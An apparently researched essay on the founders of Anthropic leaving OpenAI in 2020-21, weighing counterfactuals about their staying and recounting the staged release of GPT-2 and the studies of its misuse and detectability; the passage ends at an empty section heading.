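# What OpenAI might have become had Anthropic's founders stayed

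## Who left OpenAI, and how can a "what if" about them be judged?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write text of their own. Its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, resigned in December 2020. His sister Daniela Amodei, the policy director Jack Clark and several of the people who had built GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, left with him or over the next few months. In 2021 the group founded Anthropic, which makes the competing Claude models. Below, "the leavers" means everyone who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to found or join Anthropic.

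Why they left is still disputed. A 2021 Financial Times article, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* (2023), attributed the split to differences over direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, while the Amodeis have said they wanted an organisation that pursued one research bet at every level. People also ask how the founders' staying would have affected the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the board's firing of chief executive Sam Altman a year later, and the restructuring of the for-profit business in 2025. Any answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if one past event had gone differently. No experiment can settle such a claim, but some are much better than others, and the good ones start from the facts of 2020.

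### OpenAI's structure up to 2020

Elon Musk, Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Musk was its main funder until he left the board in February 2018. That spring OpenAI published a charter that committed it to making sure artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In an unusual provision, the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to AGI first.

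Donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed. In March 2019, it announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars, and that no existing legal form would let it raise that much and keep its mission (OpenAI, 2019). So it created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million stake could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

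The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without one could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the charter came first, even at the expense of their returns. Outsiders had doubts from the start. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Human-Centered Open AI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (2019) asked what the change meant for the mission. But the arrangement lasted in outline for years. OpenAI (2025) announced that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and promised that the nonprofit would stay in control.

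In March 2019 the board had eight members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chairman and chief technology officer Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. None of the people who left to found Anthropic was on the board.

OpenAI had around 100 employees in three areas, which it called capabilities, safety and policy. By late 2020, people who later left ran safety and policy and shared responsibility for directing research, but none of them had a vote on the board.

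### The people who left and the people who stayed

| Person | Job at OpenAI | What the job controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | The direction of research, jointly with Sutskever |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | The safety and policy teams |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | The policy team, under Daniela Amodei |
| Tom Brown | Engineering lead for GPT-3 | The building of OpenAI's largest language model |
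| Sam McCandlish | Research lead | Work on scaling laws |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant | No staff; worked with McCandlish on scaling laws |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability | The team studying what happens inside neural networks |
| Benjamin Mann | Technical staff | No team; served on security and safety working groups |

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve as its makers add size, data and computing power. The leavers' work on these laws gave OpenAI a reason to bet on ever larger models, and several of them had built the models that OpenAI went on to sell, so it is wrong to picture them as a safety department in revolt.

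Accounts disagree on how many people left, mostly because they count different things. In its notice of 29 December, OpenAI (2020) mentioned Dario Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues. The Greek newspaper To Vima, carrying a 2026 Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, gives the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees". The table has eight names, or seven without Kaplan, who was a consultant. Career profiles add at least five more people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic: Amanda Askell, Tom Henighan, Danny Hernandez, Nicholas Joseph and Kamal Ndousse. Some of these departures came in January and February 2021, too late for a count made in December. Other people had quit OpenAI earlier and joined Anthropic afterwards, and they could reasonably be included or left out.

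OpenAI's alignment team, which researched how to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, had seven members at the time of the split. In 2022, four were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, left separately in early 2021 to do his own research, and Jan Leike, who would resign in 2024, arrived to lead alignment work. So the departures to Anthropic took senior managers who cared about safety, and much of OpenAI's best engineering talent, more than they took alignment researchers. A "what if" in which the leavers stayed is therefore mainly about the effect of keeping those managers and engineers.

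Altman, Brockman and Sutskever kept their positions. The biggest change below them was to the role of Mira Murati, who had helped lead the launch of OpenAI's first commercial product earlier in 2020. OpenAI named her senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in the same notice that announced Dario Amodei's exit, and Altman called safety "a key part" of her new role. This made one executive responsible for research, safety and products. Combining those duties would have been much harder if the people who left had stayed, since two of them held jobs that her new role drew on.

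### How to test a counterfactual

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments in 1996, and most later writers on the method have kept them with small changes. A writer should state exactly what is changed and what would supposedly follow. The steps in between should be compatible with the change and with each other. The writer should alter as little established history as possible, and the steps should agree with accepted theory and accepted statistics. Finally, the steps should have consequences that somebody can check in the real world, a criterion Tetlock and Belkin call projectability.

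A "what if" must be clear because its answer can depend on how the change came about. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) asks what he would have eaten had there been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished the oatmeal, he would have eaten bread. If he had skipped the shopping, he might have eaten nothing, because there would have been no bread either. "Had the leavers stayed" likewise doesn't specify what would have led them to stay, and at least three scenarios fit.

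Staying without new powers means that the leavers keep their 2020 jobs and nothing else changes. Staying on their terms means that OpenAI gives Dario Amodei the direct line to the board that he reportedly demanded, and gives the leavers a veto over releases on safety grounds. The veto was not among the reported demands; it is an assumption added to test how much formal power would have mattered. Leaving later means that they stay in 2020 but leave before the end of 2023, either by choice or after losing a fight. A claim about ChatGPT that is true in one of these scenarios may be false in the others, and much of the argument over the leavers goes wrong because people mix them up.

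*Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) argues that a "what if" about a decision rewrites less history the closer people came to choosing otherwise. An option they rejected because its drawbacks outweighed its benefits does not count as a small rewrite. The departures from OpenAI are hard to judge by this rule. According to To Vima, Altman went to Dario Amodei's house to ask him to stay, so the possibility was real. But Amodei answered that he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

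Staying without new powers therefore leaves OpenAI's institutions unchanged but requires Amodei to accept what he had just refused. Staying on their own terms requires Altman to make concessions he did not make and to grant a veto as well. Leaving later probably requires the smallest change to history. According to the same report, Amodei considered resigning around 2017 and stayed in 2018 because of a promise from Altman, so another uneasy truce is easy to imagine. The other two scenarios are still useful because, as Virmajoki argues, even a far-fetched change can reveal a cause. Imagining a veto, for example, can help show how much the lack of one mattered.

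Arguments of this sort tend to fail because their steps are incompatible. The standard example, which Levy retells, is Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown nearly as fast without railways, in part because inventors would have produced the motor car sooner. Jon Elster replied that a country with the technology for cars would have had the technology for railways too. It would be a similar mistake to imagine that the leavers had a veto over releases but everyone else was unchanged. Altman would have signed away that control in 2020 only if he had different priorities or his board had forced him to, and either would have changed OpenAI's later decisions whether or not anyone ever used the veto.

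A usable claim also needs a causal link: it should name the decision, the person who would have decided differently and the power that person had. "They cared about safety, so OpenAI would have been safer" omits this link. The claim should also have consequences that can be checked. If the people who left would have held back a chatbot at OpenAI, some sign of the same caution ought to appear at Anthropic, where they were in charge. That check is imperfect, because Anthropic always had OpenAI to compete with, but it is far better than guessing at their characters.

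These judgments become less certain the further they reach past the split. If a forecast needs four steps, and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before, the chance that all four happen is about 41 percent. ChatGPT came two years after the split, Altman's firing three, and the restructuring more than four, so claims about the later events deserve less confidence. Levy also warns that some events push history back onto its old course. He cites McGeorge Bundy, the American national security adviser, on the 1965 attack at Pleiku, which people often blame for the escalation in Vietnam. Bundy said Pleikus are like streetcars, and if you miss one, another will be along shortly. Similarly, if OpenAI had delayed its chatbot, another company might have released one a few months later, and OpenAI would then have had to respond.

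Levy describes the temptation to build "counterfactuals of convenience", which support what the speaker already wanted to believe. Nearly every witness to the events of 2020 has a motive to build one. Anthropic's founders look better if staying was hopeless, and OpenAI's leaders look better if the departures made no difference to safety.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) names the two sides of the choice that the leavers faced. People in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or stay and press for change, which he calls voice. He points to cases, such as public schools and Nigeria's railways, where departures failed to improve the organisation and also ruined the chances of those who stayed to complain, because the people who left cared most about quality.

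On that reading, the people who left made things harder for the critics who stayed at OpenAI. But Hirschman had in mind people who stop caring about the place they left, and he allowed that a conspicuous exit meant to influence those who remain is closer to voice. Anthropic fits that description fairly well, since its founders went on criticising OpenAI and competing with it, a kind of pressure they couldn't have applied as vice presidents there.

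How well voice works also depends on how easily the speaker could leave. *Taking Voice Seriously*, written fifty years after Hirschman, argues that leaders respond to unhappy members who can leave easily and to those who cannot leave at all, but respond less well to those in between. The argument concerns public services and applies to a company only by analogy. Still, researchers who had just built GPT-3 could find money and jobs elsewhere, so their complaints should have carried weight as long as their threat to leave was believable. If they had stayed without new powers, that threat might have been their best tool.

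### Four ways their presence could have mattered

Those who left could most obviously have influenced OpenAI through their formal authority, but the evidence from 2020 suggests that this authority was limited. To Vima reports that when Dario Amodei became vice president of research, Altman told the board in a November 2019 email that Amodei would report to him and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Amodei's authority came from Altman, who as chief executive could override it. None of the people who left had a job that gave them the right to stop a product.

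The people who left had more influence than their titles suggest, because they controlled research staff and computing power. To Vima describes a quarrel over the company's most important project, which produced the GPT models. Daniela Amodei led it with the researcher Alec Radford. Brockman, a co-founder and board member, wanted to join, but she refused. When Altman pressed her, she offered to give up the job rather than have Brockman on the project, and the two men reluctantly gave way. This is one report, based on interviews with people close to the quarrel, and keeping a colleague off a team is easier than keeping a finished product off the market. But it shows that the leavers could win against the company's top leaders when the work depended on them.

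The people who left could also have affected who sat on the board. Karnofsky, one of the eight directors in 2019, was married to Daniela Amodei. He left the board after the split, and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, joined it in 2021. If the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI, Karnofsky might have kept his seat, or the board might have judged the marriage a conflict of interest and asked him to go. He would not necessarily have voted as his wife wanted, and he had only one vote. But the board was small and could dismiss the chief executive, so a single seat could matter a good deal.

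The last way the leavers' staying could have changed OpenAI is by preventing Anthropic from existing, at least for a while. OpenAI would not have had to compete with Anthropic for researchers, or with a chatbot built by people who knew its methods. There would also have been one fewer candidate for the help that OpenAI promised in the merge-and-assist clause. Virmajoki recommends analysing such cases by holding the intermediate factor fixed, which here means asking what the leavers would have changed from inside OpenAI and, separately, what the lack of a rival would have changed. The two effects could run in opposite directions. Without competition from Anthropic, OpenAI might have felt less hurry, and it might also have felt less need to show that it took safety seriously. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned for a rival. The December 2020 notice predicted that the new project would "probably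 focus less on product development and more on research", and Altman looked forward to a collaborative relationship for years to come.

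## Why did they leave, and on what terms might they have stayed?

In public, the leavers and OpenAI parted on friendly terms. At the staff meeting where he announced his resignation, Dario Amodei thanked Altman by name and said that "we share the same goal", and OpenAI quoted him in its notice later that month. His words are poor evidence of what he thought, because the two sides had just agreed not to disparage each other, according to an article Kevin Roose published in the Atlantic in September 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the quarrel came out in 2025 and 2026, after reporters obtained emails, private notes and many interviews.

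### The accounts and their witnesses

*Gods and Demons*, the tenth chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), interprets the split, which insiders called "The Divorce". Her reporting on OpenAI draws on more than 90 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Hagey and Jin's Wall Street Journal article, which To Vima carried, followed in March 2026 and draws on interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the leaders.

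Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long profile of Altman in the New Yorker in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, the profile draws on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including notes Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes it at length. Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a book and obtained unpublished emails and chat logs. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarize his findings in detail in Chinese.

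These reporters spoke to hundreds of people, but only a handful were in the room for the worst quarrels, so several of the accounts probably rely on the same few memories. Those witnesses also have reasons to remember selectively. Fortune (2026) quotes a message to Anthropic's staff in which Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". Altman had described one of Anthropic's advertising campaigns as "clearly dishonest". Both companies were preparing to go public, and Anthropic was marketing itself as the healthier choice. Emails from the time and Amodei's notes are therefore better evidence than interviews given in 2026, though the notes record only his side of the quarrel.

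### The plan to sell AGI to governments

Dario Amodei and Brockman disagreed before they were colleagues. In early 2016 Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy that took the dangers of AI seriously. Brockman knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe and often visited. Hagey and Jin report that one day Brockman argued that the people building AI ought to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman later saw this conversation as an early sign of how OpenAI and Anthropic would differ.

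Amodei joined OpenAI that summer. The following year, Musk had Brockman and Sutskever list every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10 and 20 percent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

In the autumn of 2017 he hired an adviser on ethics and policy, who suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the lab could coordinate the AI companies and later help bring about an international agreement on advanced AI. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman saw in this a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to upset the balance between them. Amodei thought the idea was close to treason and considered quitting.

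Five people described the scheme, known as the "countries plan", to Roose. In 龙's summary of their account, Brockman and Sutskever expected governments to take AGI away from private companies eventually, so OpenAI might as well auction the rights beforehand and spend the money on building it. In 量子位's milder summary of the same article, the leaders began with the idea of a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, and only later considered having the United States, China, Russia and others pay and compete for early access.

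In December 2017, Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to argue that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He wrote that OpenAI should be working for the benefit of humanity. The email is the best evidence that his objections to the leadership had a basis in principle, because he wrote it three years before he had a rival company to promote.

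OpenAI denies the central charge. A spokesperson told the Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Brockman says he was not serious. Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by thezvi, found documents and witnesses that suggest otherwise. Executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor. Jack Clark recalled that Brockman wanted to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma", in which every nation would have to pay because it would be dangerous to be the one that refused. Clark is a founder of Anthropic and not a neutral witness, but people do not usually discuss an idea with a potential donor unless they are serious about it. OpenAI's denial may be accurate in a narrow sense, since selling early access to AGI is different from selling AGI outright.

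The reporters also disagree about how the plan ended. Farrow and Marantz write that OpenAI dropped it after several employees talked about resigning. Hedley, who was then on the staff, told them that Altman worried more about losing people than about starting a war between great powers. In Roose's account, the plan lapsed once Microsoft's money arrived, which was not until 2019. Both accounts could be partly right, if the staff stopped the plan and Microsoft's money removed any reason to revive it. But if Farrow and Marantz are right, this is the clearest known case of OpenAI employees with no formal power stopping something their leaders wanted. They did it by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's founders could still have made that threat if they had stayed.

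### Altman's promises in 2018

Musk's exit in early 2018 left OpenAI without a clear leader. Altman met Amodei, and the two agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the firings. Amodei said he would stay if neither man was in charge, and Altman promised that neither would be. Soon afterwards, at a meeting about who would report to whom, Brockman said that Altman had also promised him and Sutskever that they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job.

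Altman, Brockman and Sutskever have all confirmed that some such arrangement existed, and dispute only its purpose. Farrow and Marantz describe a secret trade in which Altman got the title of chief executive and agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. Altman rejects that description and says he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman says Altman made the offer informally and unprompted, and that he and Sutskever objected to it.

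Altman could have kept both promises as worded, since being able to ask the chief executive to resign is not the same as running the company. But Amodei believed he had bargained for a company in which Brockman and Sutskever would not hold ultimate power, and he learned by accident that they might. The episode helps explain what he asked for in 2020, when he wanted authority that did not depend on Altman keeping his word.

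### The quarrels of 2018 to 2020

The Amodeis kept Brockman off the project that produced the GPT models. Hagey and Jin report that Dario Amodei told a staff meeting that one reason was that Alec Radford, whose research had started the project, did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified and felt that the executives were using his preferences to fight each other.

Some of the quarrels were about credit. Amodei was angry in 2018 when he learned, from a request by Brockman to check a slide, that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He also resented Brockman for discussing the charter on a podcast, because he thought he had contributed more to the charter than Brockman had. When Altman made Amodei vice president of research in 2019, the terms included publicity equal to that of Brockman and Sutskever.

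Roose reports that Amodei was already close to giving up that year. He wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could undo it. He considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Jared Kaplan, a consultant, suggested that the people who cared about safety start their own company. Amodei also came to believe that Altman had misled him about a term in the Microsoft contract and about which customers had early access to GPT-3. Altman says he does not remember the contract dispute.

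The worst confrontation came a few months after the promotion. Hagey and Jin report that Altman met Dario and Daniela Amodei in a conference room and told them they were scheming to undermine him, by getting other staff to complain about him to the board. They denied it. He said he had heard it from another senior executive. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began to shout at him.

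Farrow and Marantz tell nearly the same story from Amodei's notes and from a person briefed on the meeting, but in their version the charge was a coup. Altman told them this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". That lesser charge is easier to believe, because Roose reports that by 2020 the siblings had gathered an inner circle with private Slack channels, and Daniela Amodei's husband was a director of the company. Altman had some reason to think a faction was forming. But the accounts contain no evidence for the specific charge about the board, and the executive he named as his source contradicted him in person.

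In March 2020 Altman asked the executives to review one another. Brockman's long review of Daniela Amodei accused her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Altman read it in advance and called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so bitter that Brockman at one stage offered to withdraw the review. He could have been describing empire-building or ordinary safety checks, depending on which processes he meant. Either way, a manager with no veto has to slow things down through procedures, and hers had already turned a co-founder who sat on the board against her.

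### Was the quarrel about safety, trust or power?

In *Gods and Demons*, Hao attributes the split mainly to safety, because Amodei and his co-founders disagreed with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Hagey and Jin accept that safety was a concern but give considerable weight to power and credit. Farrow and Marantz focus on whether Altman can be believed, and quote Amodei's verdict that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Harvey (2026), in *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, calls the split a personal falling-out that became an ideological one. That is doubtful, because the argument about telling the public and the email about the countries plan both came before the worst of the personal quarrels.

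In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said he left because of a different vision and a lack of trust. Mint reports that he saw no point in arguing with someone when shared vision and trust were both missing, and thought it better for each side to go its own way. This is hard to reconcile with his farewell speech about a shared goal. The agreement not to disparage OpenAI explains some of the difference, and five years of competition may explain more of it.

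Hao also suggests why safety and trust are so hard to separate. Amodei believed that whoever controlled AGI might decide what happened to humanity, so he saw a chief executive who told people what they wanted to hear as himself a danger, even if he hired plenty of safety researchers. An employee of an ordinary software company could have found Altman just as slippery and concluded only that he was a difficult boss.

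Some of the leavers' former colleagues are less charitable. One told Roose that Amodei often declared that OpenAI had to do something because it was morally right. Saying that something was "because of safety" became a shortcut to winning any argument, which annoyed the teams that did not work on safety. According to 量子位's summary of the complaint, anyone who disagreed with him sounded as if they did not care about safety, and OpenAI's leaders suspected him of using the word to gain control of decisions. People at OpenAI still describe the Amodeis as hungry for power, and as hypocritical for warning about a race that they are helping to speed up. Hao criticises each camp for claiming the moral authority to keep AI under its own control.

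If colleagues resented the argument from safety because it worked, then the people who left had real influence in 2020, though not a veto. But arguments that people resent tend to become less persuasive, and this one would probably have worked less well in 2022, when OpenAI was larger and had more people whose job was to sell products.

Altman attributes the continuing departures of safety researchers partly to his "vibes", which, according to The Decoder, he told the New Yorker do not suit much of the traditional work on AI safety. He also said that some people want a leader who is certain and never changes course, which is difficult in a field that changes so fast. On that view, much of what Amodei called deception was Altman changing his mind. That could explain some broken promises. If the Amodeis' account of the 2020 meeting is accurate, however, Altman also denied a statement minutes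 after making it, which a change of mind would not explain.

Distrust is probably the best single explanation, because when Altman tried to keep him, Amodei asked for powers that would still protect him if Altman broke a promise. If they had disagreed only about the level of risk, Altman might have settled the matter by promising more safety researchers or slower releases.

### The retention talks

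By late 2020 a group had formed around Amodei to start a new company. Hagey and Jin report that when Altman came to his house, Amodei set two conditions, a direct line to the board and no work with Brockman. Roose reports another demand, that the safety team, led by Amodei, be able to stop the release of any new product. Hagey and Jin do not mention it. If Roose is right, those who left did ask for a veto on safety grounds, so the counterfactual does not have to assume that they wanted one.

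The accounts are compatible, since Amodei could have asked for all three things, but they differ on which one was decisive. In Hagey and Jin's version, the direct line to the board was his minimum, so Altman might have kept him by granting that and separating him from Brockman. In 量子位's version, the veto was the most important condition, and the talks broke down over it. OpenAI refused it. According to 龙, Amodei had expected a refusal and hoped the demand would push Altman to compromise. Negotiators who expect a refusal have often already decided to leave, but Amodei may also have been asking for more than he needed.

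During the talks, the seven future founders used a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a business-school term for what a negotiator will do if talks fail. A negotiator with a better alternative has less reason to give way. In the channel, they discussed which researchers to take with them, where to raise money, how many graphics processors (the chips that train AI models) they would need, and what to call the company.

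Once it was clear that Altman would not meet the conditions, the group hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations over their exit. Roose reports these terms:

- The leavers had a few weeks in which to recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted, after which they could not poach anyone for a year.
- They could take some internal research documents with them.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

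These terms were generous for people about to become competitors, and they suggest that OpenAI expected them to form a small research group. It had some reason to, since Roose reports that Amodei's founding plan described a laboratory of about 50 people. At the December meeting, Amodei announced that he and six others were leaving, and Clark typed into the chat that he loved everyone. Their screens then went black, as OpenAI had removed them from the call, cancelled their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

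In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, which he thought included OpenAI, hoped to improve the world by selling useful products and eventually AGI. Public-good companies would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was a mix of 75 percent public good and 25 percent market, so he did not object to commerce as such. His reported conditions for staying are consistent with this. They concerned whom he answered to, whom he worked with and who could stop a release, and none would have ended the partnership with Microsoft or the sale of access to GPT-3.

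### Three versions of staying

If Amodei had stayed without new powers, he would still have worked under Altman and been bound by his promise not to denigrate other people's projects. He and his allies could have argued, drafted procedures, withheld their researchers' help and threatened to resign, but they could not have forbidden anything.

By December 2020, the founders were unlikely to stay without concessions. Amodei had stayed through earlier crises, but he had received a promise in 2018 and a promotion in 2019, and now he had six co-founders ready to leave with him. The most plausible reason for them to stay anyway is a failure to raise money. The group held its first meeting as a company with no computers, graphics processors or data, and if investors had turned them away, several might have reconciled with OpenAI. It is also easier to imagine them staying if events had diverged in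 2019, before Kaplan's suggestion became a plan.

*Staying on their terms* means OpenAI grants all three conditions. The reported veto covered new product releases. It would have given him no say over what OpenAI trained, whose money it took or how it organised itself, so it matters much more for ChatGPT than for the later restructuring.

This is the least plausible version. Altman would have had a senior executive he could not manage, Dario Amodei, reporting to a board that included Amodei's brother-in-law. He would also have had to impose the arrangement on Brockman, a co-founder and director. If the 2018 pact still held, Brockman and Sutskever could together have asked Altman to resign for agreeing to it. But some of the conditions were easier to grant than others. Altman had already kept Brockman away from one project at the Amodeis' insistence, and a chief executive gives up less power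 by changing a reporting line than by granting a veto. If Amodei's demand for a veto was an opening bid, a partial bargain was possible, giving him access to the board but no power over releases.

That bargain would probably have led to the last version, *leaving later*, because the earlier truces had not lasted. Amodei discovered the problem with the 2018 promise soon after Altman made it, and the November 2019 agreement held for only a few months before the shouting in the conference room. A new agreement in December 2020 would have had to hold for almost two years, among people who had just read one another's hostile reviews, to keep him at OpenAI until ChatGPT came out.

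Leaving later is therefore the most likely of the three, but its effects would have depended heavily on the date. If they had left in the summer of 2021, Anthropic would have started some months later and perhaps little else would have changed. If they had left in 2023, they would have been at OpenAI when it decided whether and when to launch a chatbot, and they would have had to build a competitor in an already crowded market. Anyone who claims that they would have delayed ChatGPT first has to explain why they would still have been at OpenAI in November 2022.

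## How did they handle the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3?

OpenAI released two language models while Anthropic's founders worked there, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. It held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months and never released GPT-3 for download. This is the most obvious evidence that Anthropic's founders would have slowed down a later product such as ChatGPT. But some of them had pushed OpenAI to build GPT-3 as fast as it could.

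### The GPT-2 announcement

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could write coherently for a page or more. About half of its attempts on popular subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

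OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might misuse GPT-2, such as writing misleading news, impersonating others, or automating abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a version about a twelfth of the size, and kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. It quoted its charter, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but believed that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

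The GPT-2 announcement had seven authors, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, but also Ilya Sutskever, who did not leave with them. Greg Brockman and Tasha McCauley, both directors, commented on drafts. This doesn't establish who made the decision, but those who left probably did not force it on reluctant colleagues. OpenAI's later report on the release had two main authors, Irene Solaiman and Miles Brundage, and neither went to Anthropic, so OpenAI had other cautious people to draw on.

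### Nine months of releases

In February, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, without promising to release the larger versions. In May, it announced a "staged release", which means publishing successively larger versions of a model while people study the misuse of each.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version available | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
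| February | 124 million parameters | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a model contract for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles use those numbers for the same models.

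OpenAI's reasons for releasing larger versions of GPT-2 changed during 2019. In May, it argued that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it planned to release the full model within a few months unless its partners' research or actual misuse gave it a reason not to. OpenAI released the full model on Tuesday 5 November, a date that ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) supports. Other organisations had released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

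During the wait, four universities and institutes studied the unreleased models under contract. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and show it their manuscripts 30 days before submitting them. They could not publish without its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral third party, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access, partly so that testers would not fear losing it if they reported something unflattering. OpenAI had no such third party, and a year after these contracts its executives were quarrelling over who could test GPT-3.

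### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether people would believe news stories written by GPT-2. They fed the model the opening of a New York Times article and selected the most readable continuations. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66 percent of the time. Stories from the two larger versions scored about 75 percent, statistically similar to the original article.

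In August, OpenAI quoted a wider gap from one group of readers, 72 percent for GPT-2 against 83 percent for the Times. The groups were probably small. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), a study that used the same kind of experiment, had 125 people read each version in its first survey. With groups of that size, an 11-point gap is only just larger than chance would easily explain.

The selected stories showed what a patient propagandist could do, but said little about mass-produced spam. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was.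 The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10:

- The 355-million version averaged 6.07.
- The 774-million version averaged 6.72.
- The full model averaged 6.91, and its lead over the 774-million version was not statistically significant.

One reader objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But none indicated they thought a machine had written what they read. Many noticed errors and explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

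OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. That was a sensible argument for the last release, but it could not show that the earlier ones had been safe. Credibility had risen more between the May and August models, and both were already public by October, the date of the study.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre studied a more specific risk, that GPT-2 could be used to write extremist propaganda. They trained it further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. They generated about 50 passages from each resulting model, prompting it with a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The models quickly picked up each ideology's vocabulary, and software could group the passages by ideology. The researchers did not test whether the propaganda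 would persuade anyone.

The results on detection were discouraging. A simple program could tell the smallest model's writing from human writing with 88 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 74 percent with the full model's writing, where guessing would give 50. OpenAI's best detector reached about 95 percent, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would need at least 99.9 percent. A detector that correctly classified 95 percent of human-written posts would still wrongly flag 50,000 in every million.

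OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion of misuse, which had died down by mid-May, but no evidence of anyone writing code for spam or phishing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could miss governments and sophisticated criminals, and they knew several governments had experimented with language models. The research therefore gave OpenAI some reassurance about amateurs but very little about professionals. Its strongest reason for publishing was that secrecy no longer worked, since determined people could build the model themselves.

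### The criticism from other researchers

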